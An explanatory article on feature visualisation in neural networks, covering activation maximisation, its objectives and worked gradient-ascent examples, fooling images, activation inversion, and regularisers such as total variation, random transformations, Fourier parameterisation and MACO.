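# Feature visualisation and feature generation: optimising inputs to a neural network whose weights are held fixed

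## Optimising an input instead of the weights

Feature visualisation is a method for studying a trained neural network. A researcher holds the network's weights fixed, picks some part of the network, and searches for an input, usually an image, that makes that part respond as strongly as possible. The search typically starts from random noise and changes it a little at a time. The resulting image gives a clue to what the part detects, such as curves or fur. The same kind of search has a less familiar use called feature generation. The researcher builds a piece of an input to have a specified effect on the network, and can then use that piece to test other tools.

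### Inputs, weights and gradients

A neural network is a function of an input, x, and a set of weights, θ. For an image, x is a list of numbers giving the brightness of every pixel in each colour. The weights are adjustable numbers, often many millions of them, that determine what the network computes from x. The network computes in layers. In a simple network, each layer multiplies the previous layer's numbers by weights, adds up the products and applies a non-linear function to the sums. The last layer of an image classifier produces one score for each class, such as "banana" or "dumbbell".

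A researcher can study any single number in this calculation. Such a number is called a unit. It may be the output of one artificial neuron, the combined response of a channel (a group of neurons that apply the same detector at different places in the image), a class score, or a weighted mixture of many neurons, which amounts to a direction in the space of their possible values. The value a unit takes for a given input is its activation, a(θ, x).

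The gradient of an activation lists how fast the activation changes with each number it depends on. Since the activation depends on both the weights and the input, it has a gradient with respect to each. For example, a toy linear unit with activation w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, weights (3, −2) and input (1, 1) has an activation of 1. Its gradient with respect to the weights equals the input, (1, 1), and its gradient with respect to the input equals the weights, (3, −2). Adding a tenth of the gradient with respect to the input to the input itself changes it to (1.3, 0.8) and raises the activation to 2.3 without changing the weights.

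In a deep network the sensitivities change as the input changes, so one has to recompute them after every small step. Backpropagation does this by starting at the chosen number and working backwards through the layers with the chain rule of calculus. In training, it computes the sensitivities of an error measure to the weights. The images stay fixed while the weights are adjusted over many examples, until most classifications are right. Input optimisation continues the same backward pass to the pixels and adjusts those instead. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) describes its method as similar to training, except that the image changes and the weights keep their trained values.

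Because the weights stay fixed, the search doesn't change the network the researcher is studying. The method needs access to those weights and, in its basic form, an input that can vary smoothly. This makes it harder to apply to text than to images, since words, unlike pixel values, can't vary smoothly.

### Visualisation, attribution and generated features

Activation maximisation is the search for an input that makes a chosen unit's activation as high as possible while the weights stay fixed. It is called feature visualisation when the purpose is to show people what the unit responds to. The technique is old for the field, but its targets have changed. *SALVE* (2025), for example, starts from random noise and optimises the pixels to activate a latent of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent the first network's activations using a few active components out of many.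 Researchers hope that these components correspond to single concepts more often than neurons do.

Attribution has a different purpose from feature visualisation, though it uses some of the same methods. It starts with a particular input, such as a photograph that the network has classified as a dog, and scores each part of that input by its contribution to the output. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) explicitly separated the two in *Feature Visualization*, at a time when some papers still called attribution "feature visualization".

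Feature visualisation and attribution are so closely related that Simonyan and colleagues introduced a version of each in the same paper, using the same gradient. For attribution, they computed the sensitivity of a class score to every pixel in a photograph and kept the largest absolute value across the colour channels. The resulting saliency map shows where a tiny change would affect the score most. Computing it takes one backward pass and leaves the photograph unchanged. They then used the maps to find objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge and reached a top-5 error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. That is respectable for a classifier trained without object locations. This error measures how well the maps find the object, but the network may be relying on something other than the object.

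Attribution maps are hard to check because there is no independent record of what the network relied on. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes that explanations, unlike predictions, come with no ground truth, and human annotations record only what matters to humans. Deleting a region of the input and observing the output is also inconclusive, because the region has to be replaced with something, and *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) points out that the replacement may introduce artefacts.

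The methods also disagree with each other. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four benchmarks, which found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that are widely treated as interchangeable. This is partly because many of the methods compute different quantities, but a user with two conflicting maps of the same photograph still has to decide what to believe.

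This problem led Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, to feature generation. They start from an image of pure noise, a reference input that represents the absence of any feature, and optimise only a small patch of it until the patch has the desired effect on a chosen class score. They can then test whether an attribution method assigns importance to the patch. Unlike a feature visualisation, which people must be able to interpret, the patch need not resemble anything and only has to have the specified effect on the output.

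### From the cat's visual cortex to DeepDream

Neuroscientists were looking for the inputs that excite a single cell long before deep networks existed. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations. Such an image is called the cell's preferred stimulus. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) presents activation maximisation as a descendant of this approach. The search is much easier in an artificial network, because someone with the weights can compute which change to an image will increase a unit's activation, whereas Hubel and Wiesel had to try images and see what happened.

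Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) named activation maximisation in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. Researchers could already show what a first-layer unit responds to by drawing its weights, which have the same shape as the input, but they had no such picture for deeper units. Erhan and colleagues trained two kinds of network on handwritten digits (28 × 28 pixels) and on patches of natural images (12 × 12). Starting from random pixels, they then followed the gradient of a unit's activation until the activation stopped rising by much. Some third-layer units in the digit networks produced digit-like shapes, and some units in the patch networks produced corners.

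They tried nine random starting points and were surprised to find that most led to roughly the same pattern. They also tested each unit's pattern on the other units, and it mostly excited the unit it belonged to. Both results suggested that the patterns described the units fairly well. On patches of 20 × 20 pixels, however, the search no longer settled on a single answer, and they suspected that the method had worked only because the smaller images were so simple.

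Four years later, Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. By their own account, they were the first to do so for an ImageNet classifier. The labels made it easier to choose what to optimise, because a classifier has one output unit for each class. In a network trained without labels, researchers must first find out which unit, if any, stands for a given category, and earlier researchers had needed a separate set of annotated images to do this. The images Simonyan and colleagues produced were recognisable but odd, with several aspects of an object's appearance crowded into one frame.

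The technique reached the general public in 2015. In *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) optimised noise into an image of a banana. They noted that this worked poorly unless they also required the image to have some of the statistics of natural images, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. They then started from an ordinary photograph and, rather than targeting a class, chose a layer and amplified whatever it already detected. A cloud that slightly resembled a bird became more bird-like, which raised the bird-related activations further, and after enough rounds a detailed bird appeared in the sky. Lower layers produced strokes and ornament, and higher ones produced whole objects. Google released the code the following month as DeepDream, and people ran their own photographs through it. DeepDream is activation maximisation with a whole layer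 as the target and a photograph as the starting point.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert turned this collection of tricks into something closer to a standard method. They visualised every channel of GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and sorted earlier papers by how strongly each constrained the image. Before 2022, researchers mostly used optimised inputs to show people what a unit responds to. Khakzar and colleagues' idea of using the optimised input as a test object whose effect is known came late, and the literature on it is still much smaller.

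### Why synthesise an image when photographs are available?

An alternative to optimisation is dataset search, which means running a large collection of photographs through the network and keeping those that activate the chosen unit most. It needs no gradient, and its results always look natural. Erhan and colleagues considered it before turning to optimisation. They saw no principled way to decide how many images to keep or how to combine them, and it was hard to tell by inspection which part of each image had caused the activation.

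The last difficulty is the most serious. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch. The unit may detect birds or branches, and more photographs will not necessarily show which, because birds and branches often appear together in the world and therefore in the dataset.

An image synthesised from noise should, in principle, contain nothing incidental to the unit's activation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) argues that because optimising an image for units that appear to detect curves reliably produces curves, there is a causal link, since everything in the image was added to make the unit fire more. That is a little too strong, because in practice the constraints that keep an image readable also affect what appears in it. The direction of the argument still seems right, because a photograph contains whatever was in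 front of the camera, while optimising for the activation does not itself favour adding a branch that fails to increase it.

"Cause" here means a cause of the activation, which may have little to do with what defines the object. When Mordvintsev and colleagues synthesised images of dumbbells, the images included muscular arms. They guessed that the training images had perhaps never shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it, in which case the arm had become part of what raised the score. The arms were evidence of a fault in what the network had learned because the images were built from noise; in a photograph of a weightlifter, they would have looked like part of the scene.

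Synthesis is also more flexible. A researcher can target two units at once or repeat the search at successive stages of training, without needing the training images, which may be unavailable. Synthesis can also reach activations that no available photograph produces. For example, *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) describes a model that predicts the responses of three visual areas of the human brain to images. Among 1,492 photographs, the highest predicted response was about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Images synthesised for the three areas reached 6.5, 9.6 and 10.3. The synthesised patterns agreed with the highest-scoring photographs (e.g. a skin-toned blob for an area associated with faces), but the paper calls them extrapolations because nobody has tested the model's predictions that far outside the range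 of real images.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, still treat dataset search and optimisation as the two established ways to visualise a unit, and criticise both. Search can only return images from a finite collection, and some of them may activate the unit weakly. A small change in the cut-off can also replace many of the chosen images and change what the unit appears to represent. Optimisation achieves high activations, but may do so with patterns unlike any natural image. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert concede that photographs show the whole range of a unit's behaviour, including middling activations, whereas optimising for the maximum usually produces one extreme example.

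It makes sense to use both methods, as Olah and colleagues recommend. Synthesis helps find what drives the unit, and photographs show how it behaves in practice and whether something else also activates it. Nguyen and colleagues successfully combined the two to study a captioning network. They synthesised images to make the network output the sentence "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches and trees with no birds, which suggested that the branch alone was enough. The network also correctly captioned a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and its caption still mentioned a bird after they removed the bird with an image editor.

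## The objective and the gradient ascent, step by step

Written as a formula, the search for an input that maximises a unit's activation f is

x* = arg max over x of [ f(x) − λR(x) ]

Here x* is the input that maximises the objective, which is the whole expression in brackets. The weights are constant, so the notation leaves them out. R(x) is the regulariser, a penalty that grows as the input moves away from the kind the researcher wants, and the number λ determines how heavily it counts against the activation.

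The search needs a limit on the input even if the result's appearance doesn't matter. When the activation is a weighted sum of the inputs, doubling the input doubles the activation, so there is no maximum. Erhan and colleagues fixed the length of x (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) by rescaling the image after every step to the average length of the images in their dataset. Simonyan and colleagues instead subtracted a penalty proportional to the squared length from the objective. With the length fixed, the best input for a first-layer unit is proportional to the unit's own weights. The method therefore reproduces the pictures of first-layer weights researchers could already draw, which is a useful check on it.

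### The loop

1. Initialise: choose a starting input x₀, such as random noise.
2. Forward pass: run the current input x through the network and compute f(x).
3. Backward pass: use backpropagation to compute the gradient of f with respect to x, written ∇f(x), and subtract λ∇R(x), the gradient of the penalty.
4. Update: move the input a short way in the resulting direction, x ← x + ε(∇f(x) − λ∇R(x)), where ε is the step size.
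5. Stop if the activation has reached a chosen threshold, has ceased to rise, or has used up a set number of steps. Otherwise return to the forward pass.

Suppose a unit has two inputs and its activation is f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂. Let the penalty be 2.5 times the squared length of x, or 2.5(x₁² + x₂²). The gradient of the activation is (3, 4) and the gradient of the penalty is (5x₁, 5x₂), so the gradient of the objective, which is the activation minus the penalty, is (3 − 5x₁, 4 − 5x₂). Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the search proceeds as follows.

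| Step | Input | Gradient of the objective | Activation | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (3, 4) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.3, 0.4) | (1.5, 2) | 2.5 | 1.875 |
| 2 | (0.45, 0.6) | (0.75, 1) | 3.75 | 2.344 |
| 3 | (0.525, 0.7) | (0.375, 0.5) | 4.375 | 2.461 |
| Limit | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0) | 5 | 2.5 |

Each step halves the remaining distance to (0.6, 0.8), where the gradients of the activation and the penalty cancel. This point is the weight vector (3, 4) divided by 5, so its direction comes entirely from the weights. Its length depends on the penalty. Halving the penalty's coefficient to 1.25 would move the point to (1.2, 1.6) and double the activation to 10. The activation that a search reaches therefore depends partly on the researcher's settings, and two activations are comparable only if those settings match.

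The step size also matters. In this example, a step of 0.2 reaches the answer in one step. A step of 0.3 overshoots to (0.9, 1.2), then swings back to (0.45, 0.6). At 0.4 the search alternates between (0, 0) and (1.2, 1.6) forever, and anything larger makes the swings grow. In a deep network the slope changes from place to place and nobody can calculate the best step size beforehand, so researchers choose it by trial and error. Erhan and colleagues found that the same value worked best for all the units in a layer.

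Most researchers keep the same loop as in 2009 but modify the plain update. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, used momentum, which adds 0.9 of the previous step to each new one, so that movements in a consistent direction build up and back-and-forth movements partly cancel. They ran a few hundred steps at one step size, reduced the size tenfold, and repeated this until the search settled. *Feature Visualization* used 2,560 steps of Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step separately for every variable. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, used a fixed 1,000 steps for three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into patches and combines information across them.

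These searches often end before they reach a maximum. With ordinary gradient steps, the images in *Feature Visualization* kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, which suggested that the search was still moving very slowly. A picture of a unit's "preferred input" may therefore show only the point at which the researcher stopped the search.

### Starting points and local maxima

The two-input example has a single peak, so gradient ascent reaches it from any starting point if the step is small enough. A deep network's activation can have many peaks as a function of the input, and the starting point determines which one gradient ascent climbs. Each peak is a local maximum, meaning that no small change to the input increases the activation, though a very different input might.

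The ascent can start from images other than the random pixels that Erhan and colleagues used. Simonyan and colleagues started from an image of zeros, which for their network represented the average training image, and added that average back to display the result. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, started from the average ImageNet image plus noise with a standard deviation of 1/255 of the pixel range. Even with noise this faint, different draws led to different local maxima and visibly different images for the same class.

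This is hard to reconcile with the results of Erhan and colleagues, who got the same pattern from most of their nine starts. The small images used in 2009 may explain some of the difference, but the 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues reports that searches from different random images often converge to similar results in larger networks too. Two images can be different local maxima and still show much the same thing. It is sensible to run the search several times. Erhan and colleagues suggested averaging the results, keeping the one with the highest activation or displaying them all, and they kept the highest of their nine. Displaying them all seems safest, because the image with the highest activation doesn't show what the others contain.

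### What to maximise

The loop works for any quantity that the network computes smoothly from the input. In the table below, a is the activation of one neuron, z is the list of all activations in a layer, and S is a class score.

| Objective | Quantity to maximise | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Single neuron | a at one position | A pattern at one place in the image |
| Channel | a averaged over all positions | The same detector's pattern across the image |
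| Whole layer | Sum of the squares of z | Whatever the layer already detects, amplified |
| Class score | S for the class, before softmax | Evidence for the class |
| Class probability | Softmax of S | Evidence for the class and against the others |
| Direction v | z·v divided by the length of z | A mixture of neurons in fixed proportions |
| Fixed value t | −(a − t)² | An input that produces a chosen activation |
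| Whole activation vector z₀ | −(squared distance from z to z₀) | What the layer retains about a particular image |

A neuron in a convolutional network depends on only part of the image. In the copy of AlexNet, an image classifier, that Mahendran and Vedaldi studied, a first-layer neuron covers 11 × 11 pixels of a 227 × 227 image, while one in the fifth convolutional layer covers 163 × 163. Outside that window the gradient is zero, so the starting noise doesn't change. Targeting a whole channel instead of one neuron fills the whole image, and *Feature Visualization* used this objective for most of its pictures. Vision transformers don't have channels in quite this sense, so Zhu and Cangelosi took one entry of the internal vector that the network keeps for each patch and combined its values across all patches.

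DeepDream uses the whole-layer objective, which exaggerates what is already in a photograph because it squares each activation. The gradient of a² is 2a times the gradient of a, so a neuron with an activation of 10 contributes a gradient ten times as large as that of an equally sensitive neuron with an activation of 1.

#### Class scores and class probabilities

The objective for an output class can be either its score, also known as a logit, or its probability. The network first computes a score for each class. Softmax then converts the scores into the probabilities that the classifier reports, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. Simonyan and colleagues maximised the score because maximising the probability produced poor images.

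They reasoned that a class's probability can rise without any new evidence for that class. Suppose there are only two classes and each has a score of 2, so each has a probability of 50%. If the search lowers the second score to −2 and leaves the first alone, the first class's probability rises to about 98%. A researcher learns little about the target class from an image that has only lost every trace of the alternatives. In 2025, Zhu and Cangelosi gave the same reason for choosing the score.

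There is a rival explanation, which is that the probability is simply harder to climb. Its gradient is

∇pᵢ = pᵢ(∇Sᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇Sⱼ)

where pᵢ is the probability of the target class and the sum runs over all classes. A classifier with 1,000 classes and no strong evidence for any of them gives the target a probability of about 0.001, and the factor pᵢ shrinks the gradient a thousandfold just when the search is starting. Maximising the logarithm of the probability removes that factor and leaves the rest. The logarithm rises whenever the probability does, so both have exactly the same maxima. If suppression of the other classes were the whole trouble, taking the logarithm shouldn't help.

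Reports conflict on whether taking the logarithm of the probability helps. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues says that it works well, and suggests that the earlier failures came from badly conditioned optimisation. *Feature Visualization* tried an equivalent reformulation and found it no better than the raw probability. However, the good results came from searches restricted to the output of a trained image generator, and *Feature Visualization* agrees that probabilities are a reasonable target under such a strong constraint. With weaker constraints, the score remains the practical choice, whichever explanation is right.

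The score's own weakness is that it ignores the other classes. An image optimised for "hartebeest", an African antelope, is likely to score highly for "impala" too, perhaps even higher than for "hartebeest". To show what distinguishes the two, the survey suggests maximising one score while minimising the other.

#### Directions and fixed values

Some concepts may correspond to a direction v, a particular mixture of neurons. *Feature Visualization* added the directions of a "black and white" neuron and a "mosaic" neuron and obtained a black-and-white mosaic. The latents of a sparse autoencoder provide many such directions.

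In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) used the objective to test directions that other researchers usually accept without checking. They trained a linear classifier on activations from ResNet50, an ImageNet network, to separate 50 images containing a concept from 50 without it, and took the classifier's weights as the concept's direction, v. Their objective divides by the length of the activation vector, so the search has to turn the vector towards v rather than just make every activation larger. The image for "car" appeared to contain vegetation and stretches of road. This fitted their finding that directions trained without any examples of the target concept, using only images that the first classifier had wrongly accepted, still averaged 74% accuracy over 148 concepts, against 81% for the ordinary ones. Accuracy alone would not have shown how much of the "car"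 direction was about the surroundings of cars.

A researcher may also want a particular activation instead of the largest. In the two-input example, suppose the target value is 2.5 and there is no penalty. Starting from (0, 0), a single step of size 0.02 on −(f(x) − 2.5)² leads to (0.3, 0.4), which has that activation. Every other point on the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 2.5, including (−0.5, 1), has the same activation and the same objective value. The search returned (0.3, 0.4) because it is the point on the line nearest to the start. An image has thousands of pixels, so many more inputs can reach the target, and the starting point and the regulariser determine much of what appears.

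### Matching a whole set of activations

Fixing the values of all the units in a layer at once narrows the choice, and turns the search into a way of finding out what the layer has kept. This is activation inversion. Mahendran and Vedaldi passed a photograph through the network, recorded a layer's activations z₀, and discarded the photograph. They then started from noise and searched for an image with the same activations, minimising

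(squared distance from z to z₀) / (squared length of z₀) + λR(x)

The division puts layers with large and small activations on a common scale. The search can recover what the layer discarded about the photograph only through the regulariser, which in this case contained just generic facts about images, such as that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

They inverted every layer of the AlexNet copy for 100 photographs not seen in training. Inverting the first few layers recovered almost the original image. The results remained photographic through all the convolutional layers but grew progressively fuzzier. The later layers, which combine information from the whole image, produced similar parts in a different arrangement. For example, a photograph of a flamingo came back as several flamingos, or parts of them, at different positions and sizes. Repeated searches gave different images with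 nearly the same activations, which shows which differences the layer ignores. From that layer onwards, the network treats these images as practically the same.

*Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2015) avoided the search by training a second network to turn activations back into images. That network recovered the colours and rough outlines of an image even from the class probabilities. A trained inverter's reconstructions can also reflect regularities in its training images, so they are less direct evidence of what a layer retains.

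Mahendran and Vedaldi measured error as the distance between activations, not between images, and expressed it as a percentage of the average distance between the activations of different photographs. At the last layer the error was only 8.5%, lower than at most others, even though the images there looked least like the originals. When they made the smoothness penalty a hundred times weaker, the error fell to 5.3%. With a weak enough penalty, the activations still matched very closely, but the image barely resembled a natural one. They therefore chose the strong penalty for the deeper layers, accepting a worse match to get an image that people could interpret.

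### Why the plain version produces noise

Without a regulariser that keeps the image natural, maximising a single unit in a deep image network also usually produces dense, high-frequency noise, with sharp changes from one pixel to the next. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues shows an image that the network classifies as a bell pepper but that looks like coloured static to a person.

In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues used gradient ascent on AlexNet's class probabilities to produce mostly unrecognisable images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. They called these "fooling images". The network's median confidence on the 50,000 photographs of the ImageNet validation set was 60.3%, or 86.7% on those it classified correctly. A high score is therefore no evidence that an image resembles the class, and because the search uses only the score, nothing in it favours images that do.

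In their explanation, a classifier learns boundaries between classes of photographs, and those boundaries also divide up the enormous space of images that nobody would ever photograph. The region assigned to "bell pepper" may be far larger than the part of it that contains peppers. Gradient ascent moves the image deeper into the region, away from the boundary, and nothing keeps it near the photographs.

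The number of pixels makes this worse. A 227 × 227 colour image consists of 154,587 numbers. If the network is roughly linear near the current image and equally sensitive to each number, then shifting every number by 1/255 of its range, in whichever direction raises the score, has as much effect as moving about 600 of them across their full range. Nobody would notice such small shifts, whereas the larger ones would be conspicuous, so activation can rise a lot without any visible structure appearing in the image.

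Gradient ascent can also produce adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. If the search starts from a photograph instead of noise, a few small steps can be enough. The survey describes a picture of a school bus that a network labels "ostrich" after a change too slight to matter to a person. Fooling images come from the same ascent with a different starting point, and an unregularised feature visualisation is in practice either a fooling image or an adversarial example.

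Part of the noise comes from how convolutional networks shrink an image. In many convolutions, the filter moves two or more pixels at a time. On a row of seven pixels, a filter that is three pixels wide and moves by two covers pixels 1–3, then 3–5, then 5–7. Pixels 3 and 5 are covered twice and the others once. If all the weights are 1 and the objective is the sum of the three outputs, the gradient along the row is 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1. In two dimensions, this unevenness forms a checkerboard, which the update adds to the image at every step. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, has a similar effect, because the backward pass sends the entire gradient to the position of that value and none to its neighbours. A deep network contains several such layers, and each adds a pattern at its own scale.

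*Feature Visualization* calls this an important part of the explanation and says that the rest is not well understood. Experiments from 2014 suggest that the gradient is not the only cause. Nguyen and colleagues made most of their fooling images by evolution, mutating images at random and keeping any that raised a class's score, without computing a gradient. After 20,000 generations of mutating individual pixels, they had images resembling static that AlexNet assigned to 45 of the 1,000 classes with at least 99% confidence. The median confidence over all classes was only 21.59%, so the gradient makes such images much easier to find. But smoothing the gradient would not remove them, because they exist whether or not a gradient is used to find them.

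Some of the unrecognisable images were regular patterns rather than noise. When the search evolved such patterns instead of separate pixels, the median confidence reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Many of the images contained something characteristic of the class, such as the orange of a starfish against the blue of water. Several repeated one motif, and removing some of the copies often lowered the confidence a little. Because the search rewards only the activation, it favours adding copies that raise it. A second network that differed only in its random starting weights gave the same top label to nearly two-thirds of the patterns evolved for the first. That would be unlikely if each image only exploited quirks of the network it was made for.

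Retraining gave mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues added the fooling images to the training data as a separate class, retrained the networks and repeated the evolution. For ImageNet, the median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, though the retrained network had learned to recognise that general style of pattern. For a small digit classifier, new fooling images still appeared after 15 rounds of retraining. These networks date from the early 2010s, but the difficulty remains. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues report that plain optimisation on ResNet50 still often produces high-frequency artefacts, and Zhu and Cangelosi advise against searching over raw pixels without constraints.

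## Constraints that keep the synthesised image readable

Researchers suppress noise in the synthesised image by steering the search towards more natural images. They can subtract a penalty for noise, require the image to keep its effect on the unit when shifted slightly, change the variables that the search adjusts, or match the image to photographs. Any of these methods can also remove a pattern that the unit detects or add one that it doesn't.

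### Penalties on the pixels

A penalty on the image's squared length, also called a norm penalty, prevents extreme colours but does little about noise, because it doesn't depend on how the pixels are arranged. The pixel strips 1, 1, 4, 4 and 1, 4, 1, 4 both have a squared length of 34, though the first has a single edge and the second alternates.

Total variation does depend on position, because it adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. For a strip, the formula is

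TV(x) = Σ |xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ|

and for an image the sum covers both horizontal and vertical neighbours. The smooth strip 1, 2, 3, 4 scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, whereas 1, 4, 1, 4 scores 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. If λ is 1, the search will prefer the alternating strip only if its activation is more than 6 higher.

The strip 1, 1, 4, 4 also scores 3, so this version penalises a single sharp edge no more than a gradual change. Some versions square the differences, which raises the edge's score to 9 and leaves the smooth strip at 3. Repeated edges score high in both versions. Zebra stripes one pixel wide would look like the strip 1, 4, 1, 4, and the penalty would suppress them as if they were noise.

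Blurring the image after every step has a similar effect. Suppose the blur replaces each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. A long row alternating between 1 and 4 becomes 2.5 everywhere after one blur, while a steady ramp doesn't change except at its ends. An edge between a run of 1s and a run of 4s softens to 1, 1.75, 3.25, 4. *Feature Visualization* notes that blurring is equivalent to a squared penalty on each frequency in the image, scaled according to the frequency. A bilateral filter, which averages a pixel mainly with neighbours of similar value, preserves edges better, but the paper describes this as only a slight improvement.

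These penalties are crude but need little computation, and researchers still use them. In December 2025, *SALVE* combined a squared-length penalty and total variation with random transformations of the image to visualise sparse autoencoder latents.

### Random shifts, rotations and scalings

Another approach is to look for an image that still activates the unit after small transformations. The objective becomes the expected activation:

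x* = arg max over x of E[ f(τ(x)) ]

where τ is a transformation drawn at random from a chosen set, and E is the average over all such draws. In practice the search draws a new transformation at every step, applies it to the image and computes the gradient through it.

For example, a unit might have eight input pixels arranged in a ring, with weights that alternate between 1 and −1. A pattern with the same alternating values gives the unit an activation of 8, but rotating the pattern by one pixel lowers the activation to −8, so the average over the two positions is 0. If the weights are instead four 1s followed by four −1s, the matching pattern gives an activation of 8 before the rotation and 4 after it, so the average is 6. A small shift therefore lowers the activation much less for a broad pattern than for a fine one.

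At each optimisation step, the code for *Feature Visualization* padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, scaled it up or down by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped the padding. Even small transformations were very effective, particularly when combined with a constraint on high frequencies.

The method assumes that the unit tolerates the transformations. If a unit responds to fine stripes only at one exact position, the search will replace them with something broader. The transformations also tend to lower the final activation. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) measured this on FlexiViT, a vision transformer, in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. When they removed the transformations from a search like the one in *Feature Visualization*, the class score rose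 from 3.22 to 12.4, but the images looked less like photographs of the class. Some of the activation lost to the transformations therefore probably came from noise. The paper also reports that deeper networks need more and larger transformations, and that for modern architectures no number of them is enough.

### Changing the variables

The choice of variables affects the search even if it doesn't change which images are possible. Suppose a unit takes two pixels as input and has the activation 3x₁ − x₂. The gradient is (3, −1), so a step along it raises the first pixel and lowers the second, which increases the contrast between them. The pixels can also be written as x₁ = 2u + v and x₂ = 2u − v, where u controls their shared brightness and v their contrast. In these variables the activation is 4u + 4v and the gradient is (4, 4). A step along this gradient changes the pixels in proportion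 to (12, 4), so both get brighter.

Every pair of pixel values still corresponds to some u and v, and every image has the same activation as before. But the steepest direction has changed, because the factor of 2 makes the shared brightness easier to change than the contrast.

*Feature Visualization* does this for whole images with the Fourier transform, F, which expresses an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves make up the broad shapes and high-frequency waves the fine detail. The search adjusts a list of coefficients z, and the image is

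x = F⁻¹(w · z)

where F⁻¹ turns waves back into pixels and w gives low frequencies more weight, as they have in photographs. Neighbouring pixel values in a photograph are highly correlated, but the Fourier coefficients are not, provided the correlation between neighbours is the same all over the image. Colours remain correlated, and *Feature Visualization* measures those correlations in the training images and removes them separately.

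The images looked better and developed faster, but *Feature Visualization* leaves unresolved whether the new variables only speed up the search or lead it to different local maxima. The distinction may not matter much if the search stops before reaching a maximum, because a search that adds fine detail slowly will have added less of it by then.

#### Several resolutions at once

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, favour broad shapes without using a Fourier transform. They enlarge a stack of smaller images to 224 × 224 pixels and add them together:

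x = ½ + ½ tanh( Σᵣ resize(Pᵣ) )

Here Pᵣ is a colour image of r × r pixels, with r ranging from 1 to 224, and the tanh function keeps the result within the permitted range. The search adjusts all of these components at once. The largest could produce any image by itself, so the others don't add to the set of possible images. But the single colour in P₁ affects all 50,176 pixels, so its gradient is the sum of theirs. In the coarse components, changes that many pixels share add up, while the alternating changes that make up noise cancel out.

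They applied the method to CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. They maximised the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the vector of a prompt such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland". Each of the 100 steps used 32 copies of the image with added noise and random shifts of up to 56 pixels, and averaged the gradients from three CLIP models. The results were coherent scenes whose energy fell roughly as the inverse square of spatial frequency, as it does in photographs.

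Fort and Whitaker compared three versions. Optimising the pixels directly produced noise-like patterns. Adding the shifts, noise and extra models introduced some structure, but only the full method produced a natural-looking picture. However, they judged the pictures by eye and reported no image-quality scores. The quality also varied between runs, and some CLIP models made poor images for no obvious reason.

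Fort and Whitaker also steered the search with additional prompts. For example, they gave the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" a negative weight, because otherwise images with the prompt's words written in them scored higher on CLIP's objective. Suppressing the writing makes a better picture, but it also hides that CLIP responds to written words.

#### Deep image prior

An untrained network can also parameterise the image. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky introduced this technique, deep image prior, in 2018, and Fort and Whitaker cite it as a sign that careful optimisation can sometimes replace training an image generator. The network under study, f, keeps its weights, while a second, convolutional network, g, with initially random weights w, turns a fixed block of noise into an image. The search maximises f(g(w)) by changing w, so the gradient passes backwards through f to the image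 and then into g.

The weights of g describe the image indirectly, and g has not been trained on photographs. But its filters apply the same calculation at every position, so changing one weight changes many pixels in a coordinated way. This makes smooth regions and repeated textures easier to produce than isolated specks. The main drawback is that a large enough g can eventually produce noise too, so the result depends on when the search stops.

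### Fixing the frequencies: MACO

All of these parameterisations delay noise but don't prevent it. Fel and colleagues used the Fourier method to visualise the classes of a vision transformer and found that the images had much more energy at high frequencies than ImageNet photographs do. They did not see this in older networks such as VGG. Their solution, magnitude-constrained optimisation (MACO), fixes the amount of energy at each frequency during the search.

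Each Fourier coefficient has a magnitude r, which is the strength of the wave, and a phase φ, which determines where its crests fall. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over a set of natural images, such as ImageNet, and optimises only the phases:

φ* = arg max over φ of E[ f(τ(F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ)))) ]

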